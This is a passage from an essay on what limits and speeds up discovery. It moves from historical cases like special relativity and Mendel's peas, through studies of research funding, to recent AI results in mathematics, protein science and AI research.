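Henri Poincaré came closer. Nielsen credits him with the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and with the idea that all these observers measure the same speed of light. Einstein derived the whole theory from these two ideas. Poincaré also nearly recognized that moving clocks actually show the altered time. But in about 1909 he still believed that some force shortens moving objects. Einstein did without the force and concluded that space and time are different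 from what physicists had assumed.

No experiment available in 1905 could have shown Poincaré that he was wrong. Patel suggested that no experiment could ever distinguish Lorentz's interpretation from Einstein's. Nielsen thought that too strong, but his own example of such evidence dates from about 1940, when physicists found that particles called muons decay more slowly when they move fast, as if their time really ran differently. So neither a missing fact nor a lack of intelligence explains Poincaré's delay. Nielsen guesses that he knew too much to let go of ideas that had served him well. Einstein had also believed in the ether, as a teenager in the 1890s, but he was less attached to it. Nielsen admits that some historians would disagree.

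Another explanation is cultural. The historian Peter Galison argued in *Einstein's Clocks, Poincaré's Maps* (2003) that railways, telegraphs and mapmaking had made synchronizing distant clocks a practical problem. Poincaré dealt with it at the French longitude bureau, and Einstein worked at a patent office that received designs for electrically coordinated clocks. This might well explain why both men asked what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, but not why only Einstein gave up the ether.

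How far Einstein advanced the discovery depends, again, on how one describes the discovery. In 1912 the physicist Wilhelm Wien proposed that Lorentz and Einstein share a Nobel Prize, because Lorentz had first found the mathematical content and Einstein had reduced it to a simple principle. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson thought that somebody else would have found the full theory, but not for at least ten years. If Isaacson was right, one physicist whose commitments differed from Poincaré's brought the theory forward by at least a decade, and a hundred more physicists with Poincaré's training and loyalties might have sped it up much less.

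### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), crossed pea plants that differed in single traits. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the offspring had round seeds. When he let those offspring fertilize themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant has two hereditary factors for a trait and passes on one of them at random. A quarter of the second generation then receives two "wrinkled" factors. He published this in 1866, and few people took notice until Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar experiments in 1900.

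In those 34 years, biologists saw chromosomes under the microscope, established that egg and sperm each contribute a nucleus, and argued that these cells must carry only half of the parent's hereditary material. This work made Mendel's paired factors easier to believe, as the accumulation explanation would predict. But Mendel had reached his conclusion by counting peas, which required none of this knowledge.

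The question had also changed. Historians including Robert Olby have argued that Mendel was mainly interested in whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and that his contemporaries read his paper as a contribution to that subject. By 1900 de Vries and others wanted to know how separate traits pass from parents to offspring, and they could find an answer in Mendel's ratios.

Some scientists in the 1860s were interested in heredity. Two years after Mendel's paper, Darwin published a long book on variation that included his hypothesis of inheritance, "pangenesis". He later called it "well-abused" but still hoped it would lead somebody to a testable version. The same book describes a cross between normal and abnormal-flowered snapdragons. In the second generation, Darwin counted 88 normal plants, 37 abnormal ones and two in between, a ratio of about 2.4 normal plants to each abnormal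 one. He had the general question, exceptional ability and numbers much like Mendel's, but he did not see what the numbers meant.

Darwin lacked a narrower question, about the proportions in which a single trait reappears. This supports the claim that a definite version of a question can arrive last. But biologists and plant breeders worked out that version themselves, and they do not seem to have taken it from any public concern with heredity. The delay was avoidable even without that question, since anyone who had compared Darwin's snapdragons with Mendel's peas in 1868 could have seen the pattern 32 years before the rediscovery.

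### Rare inventions and discoveries ahead of their time

The history of the bow suggests that accumulated knowledge does not make useful inventions inevitable, even where people have the materials. Farming and writing began independently in several parts of the world, but the bow seems to have been invented independently much less often. Hunters in southern Africa probably used it more than 60,000 years ago, and it later spread across Africa, Asia and Europe. Aboriginal Australians did not use it, and people lived in the Americas for thousands of years before it arrived, probably from Asia. Both groups had wood, cord and sharp points, and good reason to want a better weapon.

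This conclusion assumes that spread is more likely than reinvention, which is hard to check because wood and cord rot. Small groups may have invented the bow several times and lost it again. A bow is also useless until the stave, the string and the arrow all work together, and a crude one may have been worse than a good spear-thrower, so hunters who tried it could sensibly have given up.

Even if only one group invented the bow, we can't assume that modern discoveries are equally rare. An isolated population with a 0.3 per cent chance of inventing the bow in any century would have a 64 per cent chance of going 15,000 years without one. With a thousand times as many independent inventors, the average wait would be about 33 years. The bow is good evidence that need and materials are not enough, but it is better evidence about small populations than about a world with millions of researchers.

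Some people seem to have been decades or centuries early, which is another argument against inevitability. In 1837 Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer, a century before Turing worked out the theory of such machines. Nobody built it, so it resembles the ignored results that Stent called premature.

Sometimes the early idea was right but nobody had the means to show it. Patel's example is William Prout, who suggested in 1815 that all atoms are made of hydrogen, so their weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Most measured weights came close, but chlorine's came out at 35.5, and more careful measurement made it 35.46, which looked even worse for Prout. Chlorine is in fact a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, which chemical methods could not separate. Chemists could not have settled the matter just by thinking about the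 nineteenth-century measurements.

Good reasoning can also succeed in one case and fail in another that looks the same. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that an unknown planet was pulling it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also turned 43 arcseconds a century faster than predicted, so they inferred another planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist. Nielsen points out that nobody could have known in advance which problem needed a new planet and which needed a new theory of gravity, so both lines of research had to continue.

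That new theory, general relativity, is perhaps the best candidate for a discovery that one person brought forward by decades. According to Nielsen, the question was obvious once physicists had special relativity. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. Einstein began in 1907 from the idea that one can't tell the effects of gravity from those of acceleration, and by 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann had proposed that gravity is a curvature of space and time. The mathematician David Hilbert competed with him for the final equations in 1915, but he started from Einstein's ideas, so he doesn't count as an independent discoverer. Some people guess that physics would otherwise have waited half a century, but nobody can check this without a second discoverer.

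Other results came late. In 1899 Frank Morley noticed that if one divides each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the two dividing lines nearest each side meet at a point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle. The theorem concerns the plane geometry that Greek mathematicians studied, yet it went unnoticed for some two thousand years. Mathematicians had the knowledge and the ability to find it, but apparently nobody had looked. Extra reasoning could probably find many theorems like this one, though few of them would matter much to the rest of mathematics.

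### Demand and invention

Famous cases are a poor sample, and people can argue about each one indefinitely. A better test is to follow many inventors or scientists and see what they do when demand changes.

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), the economist Jacob Schmookler sorted American patents by the industry that would use the invention and compared them with how much each industry was investing. In railways, where his records were longest, patents rose and fell with investment, usually after a delay. Across industries, the number of patents on new equipment was roughly proportional to earlier investment. Schmookler also studied the histories of more than 900 important inventions in railways, farming, oil refining and papermaking. When the sources recorded what had prompted the inventor, it was almost always a practical problem or a chance to make money, and hardly ever a recent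 scientific discovery.

This is strong evidence that demand affects what inventors work on, but weaker evidence about progress, because a patent count treats a better coupling and a new kind of engine alike. It also doesn't show whether the railway boom produced extra inventors or took them from other industries. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1974, much as Ogburn had, that need is not enough, since people could do little about infectious diseases before bacteriology. Schmookler's proportional rule may hold only among industries whose problems inventors already know how to tackle.

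More demand would create more research only if more people became researchers. *Defensive Hiring* estimates that a 10 per cent rise in pay would have increased the number of researchers by about 1.7 per cent in 1970–1995 and about 0.7 per cent in 1996–2019 (elasticities of 0.17 and 0.07). A field that suddenly becomes important must therefore take most of its researchers from other work, at least until it can train new ones.

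### The cost of changing direction

Researchers don't change topics easily either. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds a grant competition on a particular topic, such as brain tumours in children. The NIH typically sets aside 2 to 3 million dollars for each competition. Myers compared each scientist's earlier publications with the topic and looked at who applied. If a scientist applied to a competition far from their usual work, that showed they considered the chance of a grant worth the trouble of changing.

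In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for a general audience, Myers (2019) estimated that a scientist would expect about 4 million dollars to change direction by 30 per cent, more than any common NIH grant provides. According to the working paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small difference in practice, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra million dollars a year. The American Economic Association adds that scientists' decisions to apply depend much more on how similar the topic is to their earlier work than on the money on offer.

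Myers also measured the grants' effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but won or lost because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. This doesn't establish that biomedical research as a whole gained, since the NIH could have spent the same money on projects that scientists had proposed themselves. Myers found that targeted competitions may still be worth their extra cost, because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

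These results make it less likely that a new public concern draws large numbers of researchers from distant fields. Those who respond will mostly be people already working in related fields, and they may find the same answer because they share the same training. The nineteenth century may have been different. Darwin had private means and Joule's family owned a brewery, so neither had to persuade a funding agency before he changed subject. An AI system that already knows many fields might also change direction easily, and could then respond to new questions faster than specialists do.

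### Sudden changes in demand

The Covid-19 pandemic suddenly raised demand for one kind of knowledge. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, measured how closely Covid-19 was related to each of the subject headings that librarians attach to biomedical papers. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in closely related subjects since the pandemic began with the change in distant ones. Related subjects became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals, and the shift displaced unrelated research.

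If displacement gives related subjects 10 more papers in leading journals and unrelated ones 10 fewer, the difference between them grows by 20 although the total hasn't changed. A large effect measured this way is therefore good evidence that demand moved effort and attention, but not that science as a whole produced more.

Demand did speed up progress on COVID-19 itself. The virus was new, so nobody could have asked for a vaccine against it earlier, but researchers had been developing mRNA vaccines for years and had studied related viruses. Several teams had working vaccines within a year, as the cultural-lag explanation predicts when a question arrives after most of the knowledge needed to answer it.

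Moving researchers to new topics can also make them less effective. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues before relations between the two countries worsened. They had more trouble getting funding than comparable scientists and were more likely to change topics. Their citations fell and stayed lower, and larger changes of topic went with lower citation impact. One likely reason is that scientists need years to learn enough about a new subject to contribute to it.

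Other studies find that researchers benefit from changing topics. *Become a better you* (2021) reports that the scientists who changed direction most also tended to have the largest gains in impact over their earlier work. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) looks at two leading machine-learning conferences after deep learning transformed the field, and finds that researchers who kept to their old topics received fewer citations. The findings are compatible if the effect of moving depends on the reason for it. The American scientists were responding to a loss of money, whereas machine-learning researchers had a powerful new method to move towards. Papers on fashionable topics also attract more citations, so citation counts may exaggerate how much knowledge the movers added.

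A field sometimes changes its questions without any new demand from outside. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al.) examined what happened to fields after a star scientist died. Outsiders began to publish more in them, drawing on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had rarely used their control over money or journals to keep others out. The mere prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have discouraged people from entering.

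When a star scientist dies, the field loses one very able person and gains no new facts or instruments. If exceptional ability were usually the scarcest requirement, one would expect such fields to decline. The newcomers' success suggests that other capable people could have contributed earlier but stayed away, perhaps because of the star's view of which questions mattered. Some of their work may have come at the expense of the fields they left. But a shortage of knowledge or talent did not cause the delay in these cases, and more researchers who deferred to the same star would not have ended it.

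## What cheaper reasoning has done to research so far

Since 2025, AI systems have made some kinds of reasoning much easier to obtain. Their results partly test what extra reasoning does to research, a test nobody can run on the nineteenth century. The test is partial because the systems are far better at some tasks than others, and because many of the results come from companies with a commercial interest in impressive ones. Interpreting a result requires knowing who posed the question, what data already existed and what limited the work.

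### Erdős problems on a fixed budget

Mathematics is the clearest case, because mathematicians write down their open questions and nobody needs a laboratory to answer them. But claims that AI has solved a problem can mislead. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, didn't know about. Recovering these forgotten results was useful, but it added no new mathematics.

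Companies also seldom reveal how often their systems fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents the benchmark partly as a remedy for this. It has 68 problems, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent. Each system tries every problem once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. The system has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. It must write its answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

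Astra's 3 per cent consisted of one disproof, which cost $218, and one proof, which cost $247. Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and different software around the model, and Astra solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
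| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch spent more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The successful attempts cost less than $6,000 in total, and the cheapest solutions to the five problems add up to less than $1,600. The total was so much higher because 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed, so much of the cost came from not knowing which problems were within reach.

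The scores probably understate what Astra could work out, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the paper could cite. A system might find the right idea and still run out of money before a computer could confirm it.

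By 29 October, after about three months, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this standard before then. The faster pace could reflect a better model, more computing power or both, but OpenAI has not published what it spent on each problem.

These results are consistent with a backlog of questions. Erdős posed or studied the problems long ago, mathematicians had a large literature to draw on, and more reasoning was enough to settle some of them. Some problems had lacked only attention. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős posed Problem 1102 in 1981, but nobody commented on its page on Bloom's site until the mathematician van Doorn did in October 2025. Within weeks he had made progress on it without AI.

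### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release is much larger but harder to interpret. The company gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts concern 372 of them, a success rate of about 9 per cent. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. If each failure used as much as each success, the total including failures was equivalent to about 32 hours for every problem solved.

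Both the rate and the cost are OpenAI's own figures. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not published which problems its model failed to solve. Outsiders therefore can't tell what kinds of problems it still can't solve. The average also leaves out some of the most important work. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a result related to the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture did not follow the standard procedure.

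OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports.

Mathematicians had posed most of the famous problems in the release, but several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the other questions, which were very specific or ran against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed these itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can already shorten part of the wait for questions, at least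 in mathematics.

Checking has barely begun. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day of release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others to repair proofs or clarify conditions, and that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. At the time of the release, Hindustan Times gave a lower figure of 34 per cent, or 127 of the 372 problems. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries about the majority that no computer has checked.

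### What a computer can and can't check

A proof that passes Lean's checks is almost certainly valid. But SiliconANGLE points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the open problem, and judge whether the result matters. Two of OpenAI's most prominent claims show why this is necessary. Both concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar reward.

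In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The answer may well be right, but mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the proof that the computer checked.

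In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. This would be half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they examined it. After they released the Lean code, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, pointed out that this weak kind of existence doesn't count under the official description of the prize problem unless one also proves further properties of the theory, which the post said OpenAI had not done. If the post is right, the model proved an easier statement than the one OpenAI announced, and Lean could not have revealed the difference.

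Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper straight in the bin. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive, telling Scientific American that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

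The release is therefore consistent with both a backlog and another bottleneck. Many of the answers had been missing for lack of reasoning, and once reasoning became plentiful, progress was limited by how many people could check and understand them. How much this slows mathematics depends on who needs to understand a proof. An AI system could build on a result that only a computer had checked, but mathematicians would have to read the proof to find new questions in it.

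Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter in September 2026 that using open problems to test AI could end lines of research early without producing new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. There are some signs that AI's results do lead to new research. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its May disproof has already inspired further work. It also claims to have disproved a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, which, if correct, would reopen many questions about algorithms. Nobody has yet counted how many new questions these results raise.

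### Independent discovery by machines

Navier-Stokes may also be a simultaneous discovery, though a doubtful one. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. It then spent millions of dollars on computing power. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier-Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

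Even by OpenAI's account, the two efforts were not entirely separate, because OpenAI took up a question after hearing news that a rival had solved one of a few famous problems. Such news is valuable because it suggests that at least one of the problems is within reach of current methods. Hadamard, by contrast, abandoned a question because of similar news.

Something similar happened after OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026. People gave the problems Astra had solved to other models without hints, and some of those models succeeded too. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the barrier is often as simple as asking the right question. This is plausible, though a model with internet access might have found the published proof. It also fits Epoch's costs, since solutions were cheap but finding out which problems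 had them was expensive.

Such repetitions are likely to become common if several companies give similar models the same lists of famous problems. We would learn little about culture or genius from them, because the companies would have chosen the problems and trained the models on much the same literature.

### AlphaFold and the data behind it

In laboratory science, questions can be just as clear, but researchers often have to wait for data before they can reason about them. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Two years later, DeepMind published predictions for about 200 million proteins, far more than biologists could have measured one at a time.

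In the 1960s Christian Anfinsen's experiments suggested that a protein's sequence determines its shape, and by the 1970s researchers were trying to predict shape from sequence. The data AlphaFold used took decades to collect. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, the archive in which Hill and Stein found races between laboratories. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. AlphaFold also compared the sequences of related proteins, which biologists had collected by the million once sequencing became cheap.

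AlphaFold cleared an enormous backlog, but only after thousands of people had spent decades making protein crystals and measuring them. It also relied on new methods and computer chips for training large neural networks. A brilliant theorist in 1975 could not have predicted protein shapes this way, though they might have found another. The case therefore fits both a backlog and a wait for data, and supports the accumulation explanation better than the view that only reasoning had been missing.

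The same data now limit what AI can do. The structures in the archive are mostly of proteins frozen or packed into crystals, but enzymes often change shape as they work. Models trained on these structures have therefore been poor at designing enzymes, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes*. Work from David Baker's research group suggests that better methods may get around part of the problem, but reasoning about static structures can't fully replace measurements of how a protein moves.

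Sometimes the data exist but are hard to retrieve. Luebbert and her colleagues asked AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public database of viruses. Even the strongest models made too many errors to build reliable datasets. When the team gave them a program designed for the task, the agents' accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. This suggests that some limits on AI in biology are easy to fix with small pieces of ordinary software.

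Testing is another limit. Anthropic reports in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others. These are the company's own results, and biologists had already studied most of the targets extensively. A laboratory still had to make and test the proteins, and using one as a drug would require much slower tests, including clinical trials.

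### An enzyme system with two claimed discoverers

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles part of the bacterial system behind CRISPR, so the discovery might lead to a new way to edit genes.

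Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had shared key findings with Claude while using it over three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

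If Anthropic is right, this is a case of independent multiple discovery. Mestre says his team made the central finding more than a year before the announcement. Earlier research had already identified the enzyme, and sequence databases contained the pattern beside it, so the accumulation explanation fits well. The success of CRISPR had also given many biologists a reason to look for similar systems. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the discoveries were not independent and are much weaker evidence of what AI can do.

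People posed the broad question in this case, but an agent found the narrower question of why this pattern lay beside this gene. It could because other scientists had already collected DNA from oceans, soil and elsewhere, most of which nobody had studied closely. Unexamined data is a backlog too, even if nobody has written down the questions it could answer.

Comparing Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years would greatly exaggerate the gain, because his team was studying the system, while the agents only found it. Anthropic says that such a search might take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Nobody at Anthropic yet knows what the system does, and no scientific journal has reviewed the research. Suppose the search would have taken two months and the laboratory work that follows takes two years. Cutting the search to a day would shorten the whole project by only about 8 per cent.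 The tenfold speed-up of biology that Amodei hopes for would also require much faster experiments.

### AI research and software

AI companies seldom have to wait for laboratory work, and they use their own systems more heavily than almost anyone else. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, but the company has not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. Anthropic reported all these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

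The two findings are compatible. In Jones's model, with his preferred value of θ, infinitely fast work on 26 per cent of the tasks would make research at most about 1.8 times as fast. The share of work that Claude leads is only a rough measure of the tasks it has taken over, and people still spend time supervising it, so the actual gain should be smaller. The index also rose so quickly that some of the effect may not have appeared yet. The lack of a doubling is therefore good evidence that partial automation does not quickly transform research, but not much evidence about full automation.

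In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues, working outside the AI companies, tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could answer two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one study with an OpenAI model ended similarly. The agents seem to have lacked research judgement, since people had supplied the questions and the agents could write the code. However, there were only two cases, and the judges may have preferred their own approach.

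A study of software by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) suggests a bottleneck later in the process. AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30 per cent rise in releases would mean that writing code had been only about 36 per cent of the work. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing faults.

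This calculation may overstate the tools' effect, because "coding activity" can rise when programmers make more small changes that achieve little. The flat downloads suggest that demand is another limit, since users may not want much more software than they already have. If there had been a large backlog of programs that people wanted and nobody had time to write, the extra releases would probably have attracted extra users. Software differs from science, but this evidence is a reason not to measure progress by how much work AI systems produce.

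### Experiments that vary reasoning and computing power separately

AI companies have expanded their research staff and computing power together, so their history doesn't show how much each contributed. Ogburn faced a similar problem, though in his case the stock of inventions grew while ability stayed the same. The way to measure each contribution is to change staff and computing power separately.

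One simple formula for the effective amount of research is L^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where L is reasoning and K is computing power for experiments. Economists might choose these exponents if a company spent a third of its research budget on people and two thirds on computers, and that split was sensible. Under this formula, doubling both inputs doubles the amount of research, but doubling reasoning alone raises it by only 26 per cent.

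This would weaken the feedback loop that Eth and Davidson describe. If software doubles 1.5 times whenever both inputs double, it doubles only 0.5 times when reasoning alone doubles. Their *r*, which determines whether progress accelerates, would fall from 1.5 to 0.5, and each improvement would take longer than the last. But the exponents come from how companies spend money today and may be wrong for a company with a thousand times as much reasoning.

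Researchers could give teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small model learn from less data, with separate budgets for thinking and for running tests. The table shows how the amount of research would change under three assumptions.

| Change in budget | Only reasoning is scarce | Only experiments are scarce | The formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times the reasoning | 8 times | No change | 2 times |
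| Eight times the experiments | No change | 8 times | 4 times |
| Eight times both | 8 times | 8 times | 8 times |

The last row is the same in every column, so a history in which both inputs grew together can't show which column is right. Results for the first two rows would distinguish the columns. Researchers could run a similar test on people by randomly assigning them different amounts of computing power and comparing how many useful improvements they find.

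A second kind of experiment would check whether improvements found in small AI systems also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can learn a lot from small tests, and a shortage of computing power matters less. A third would train old and new systems on both old and new data, to measure how much of recent progress came from better data. If most of the progress came from data, cleverer algorithms may matter less than the work of collecting or creating it.

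Tests in mathematics can't replace these, because computing power in that field is mostly used for reasoning. Epoch suggests measuring how the number of Erdős problems solved grows with the budget for each attempt and with the number of attempts. That would show how quickly the gains from extra reasoning shrink, but not what happens when reasoning has to wait for experiments. Trammell's proposed test with ever larger groups of AI systems would show how many can usefully work at once.

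The main difficulty is cost. Testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale requires training a system at that scale, which only a few companies can afford. Results from smaller experiments may be misleading about larger ones, and results from AI research may not apply to biology, where an equivalent study would have to vary the number of laboratory tests.

In all these designs, the experimenter also supplies the question. To test whether AI can shorten the wait for questions, researchers would have to let some agents choose their own problems, give other agents problems chosen by people, and ask experts to judge the results without knowing who chose each problem. Even then, the experts might undervalue a question whose importance nobody can see yet.
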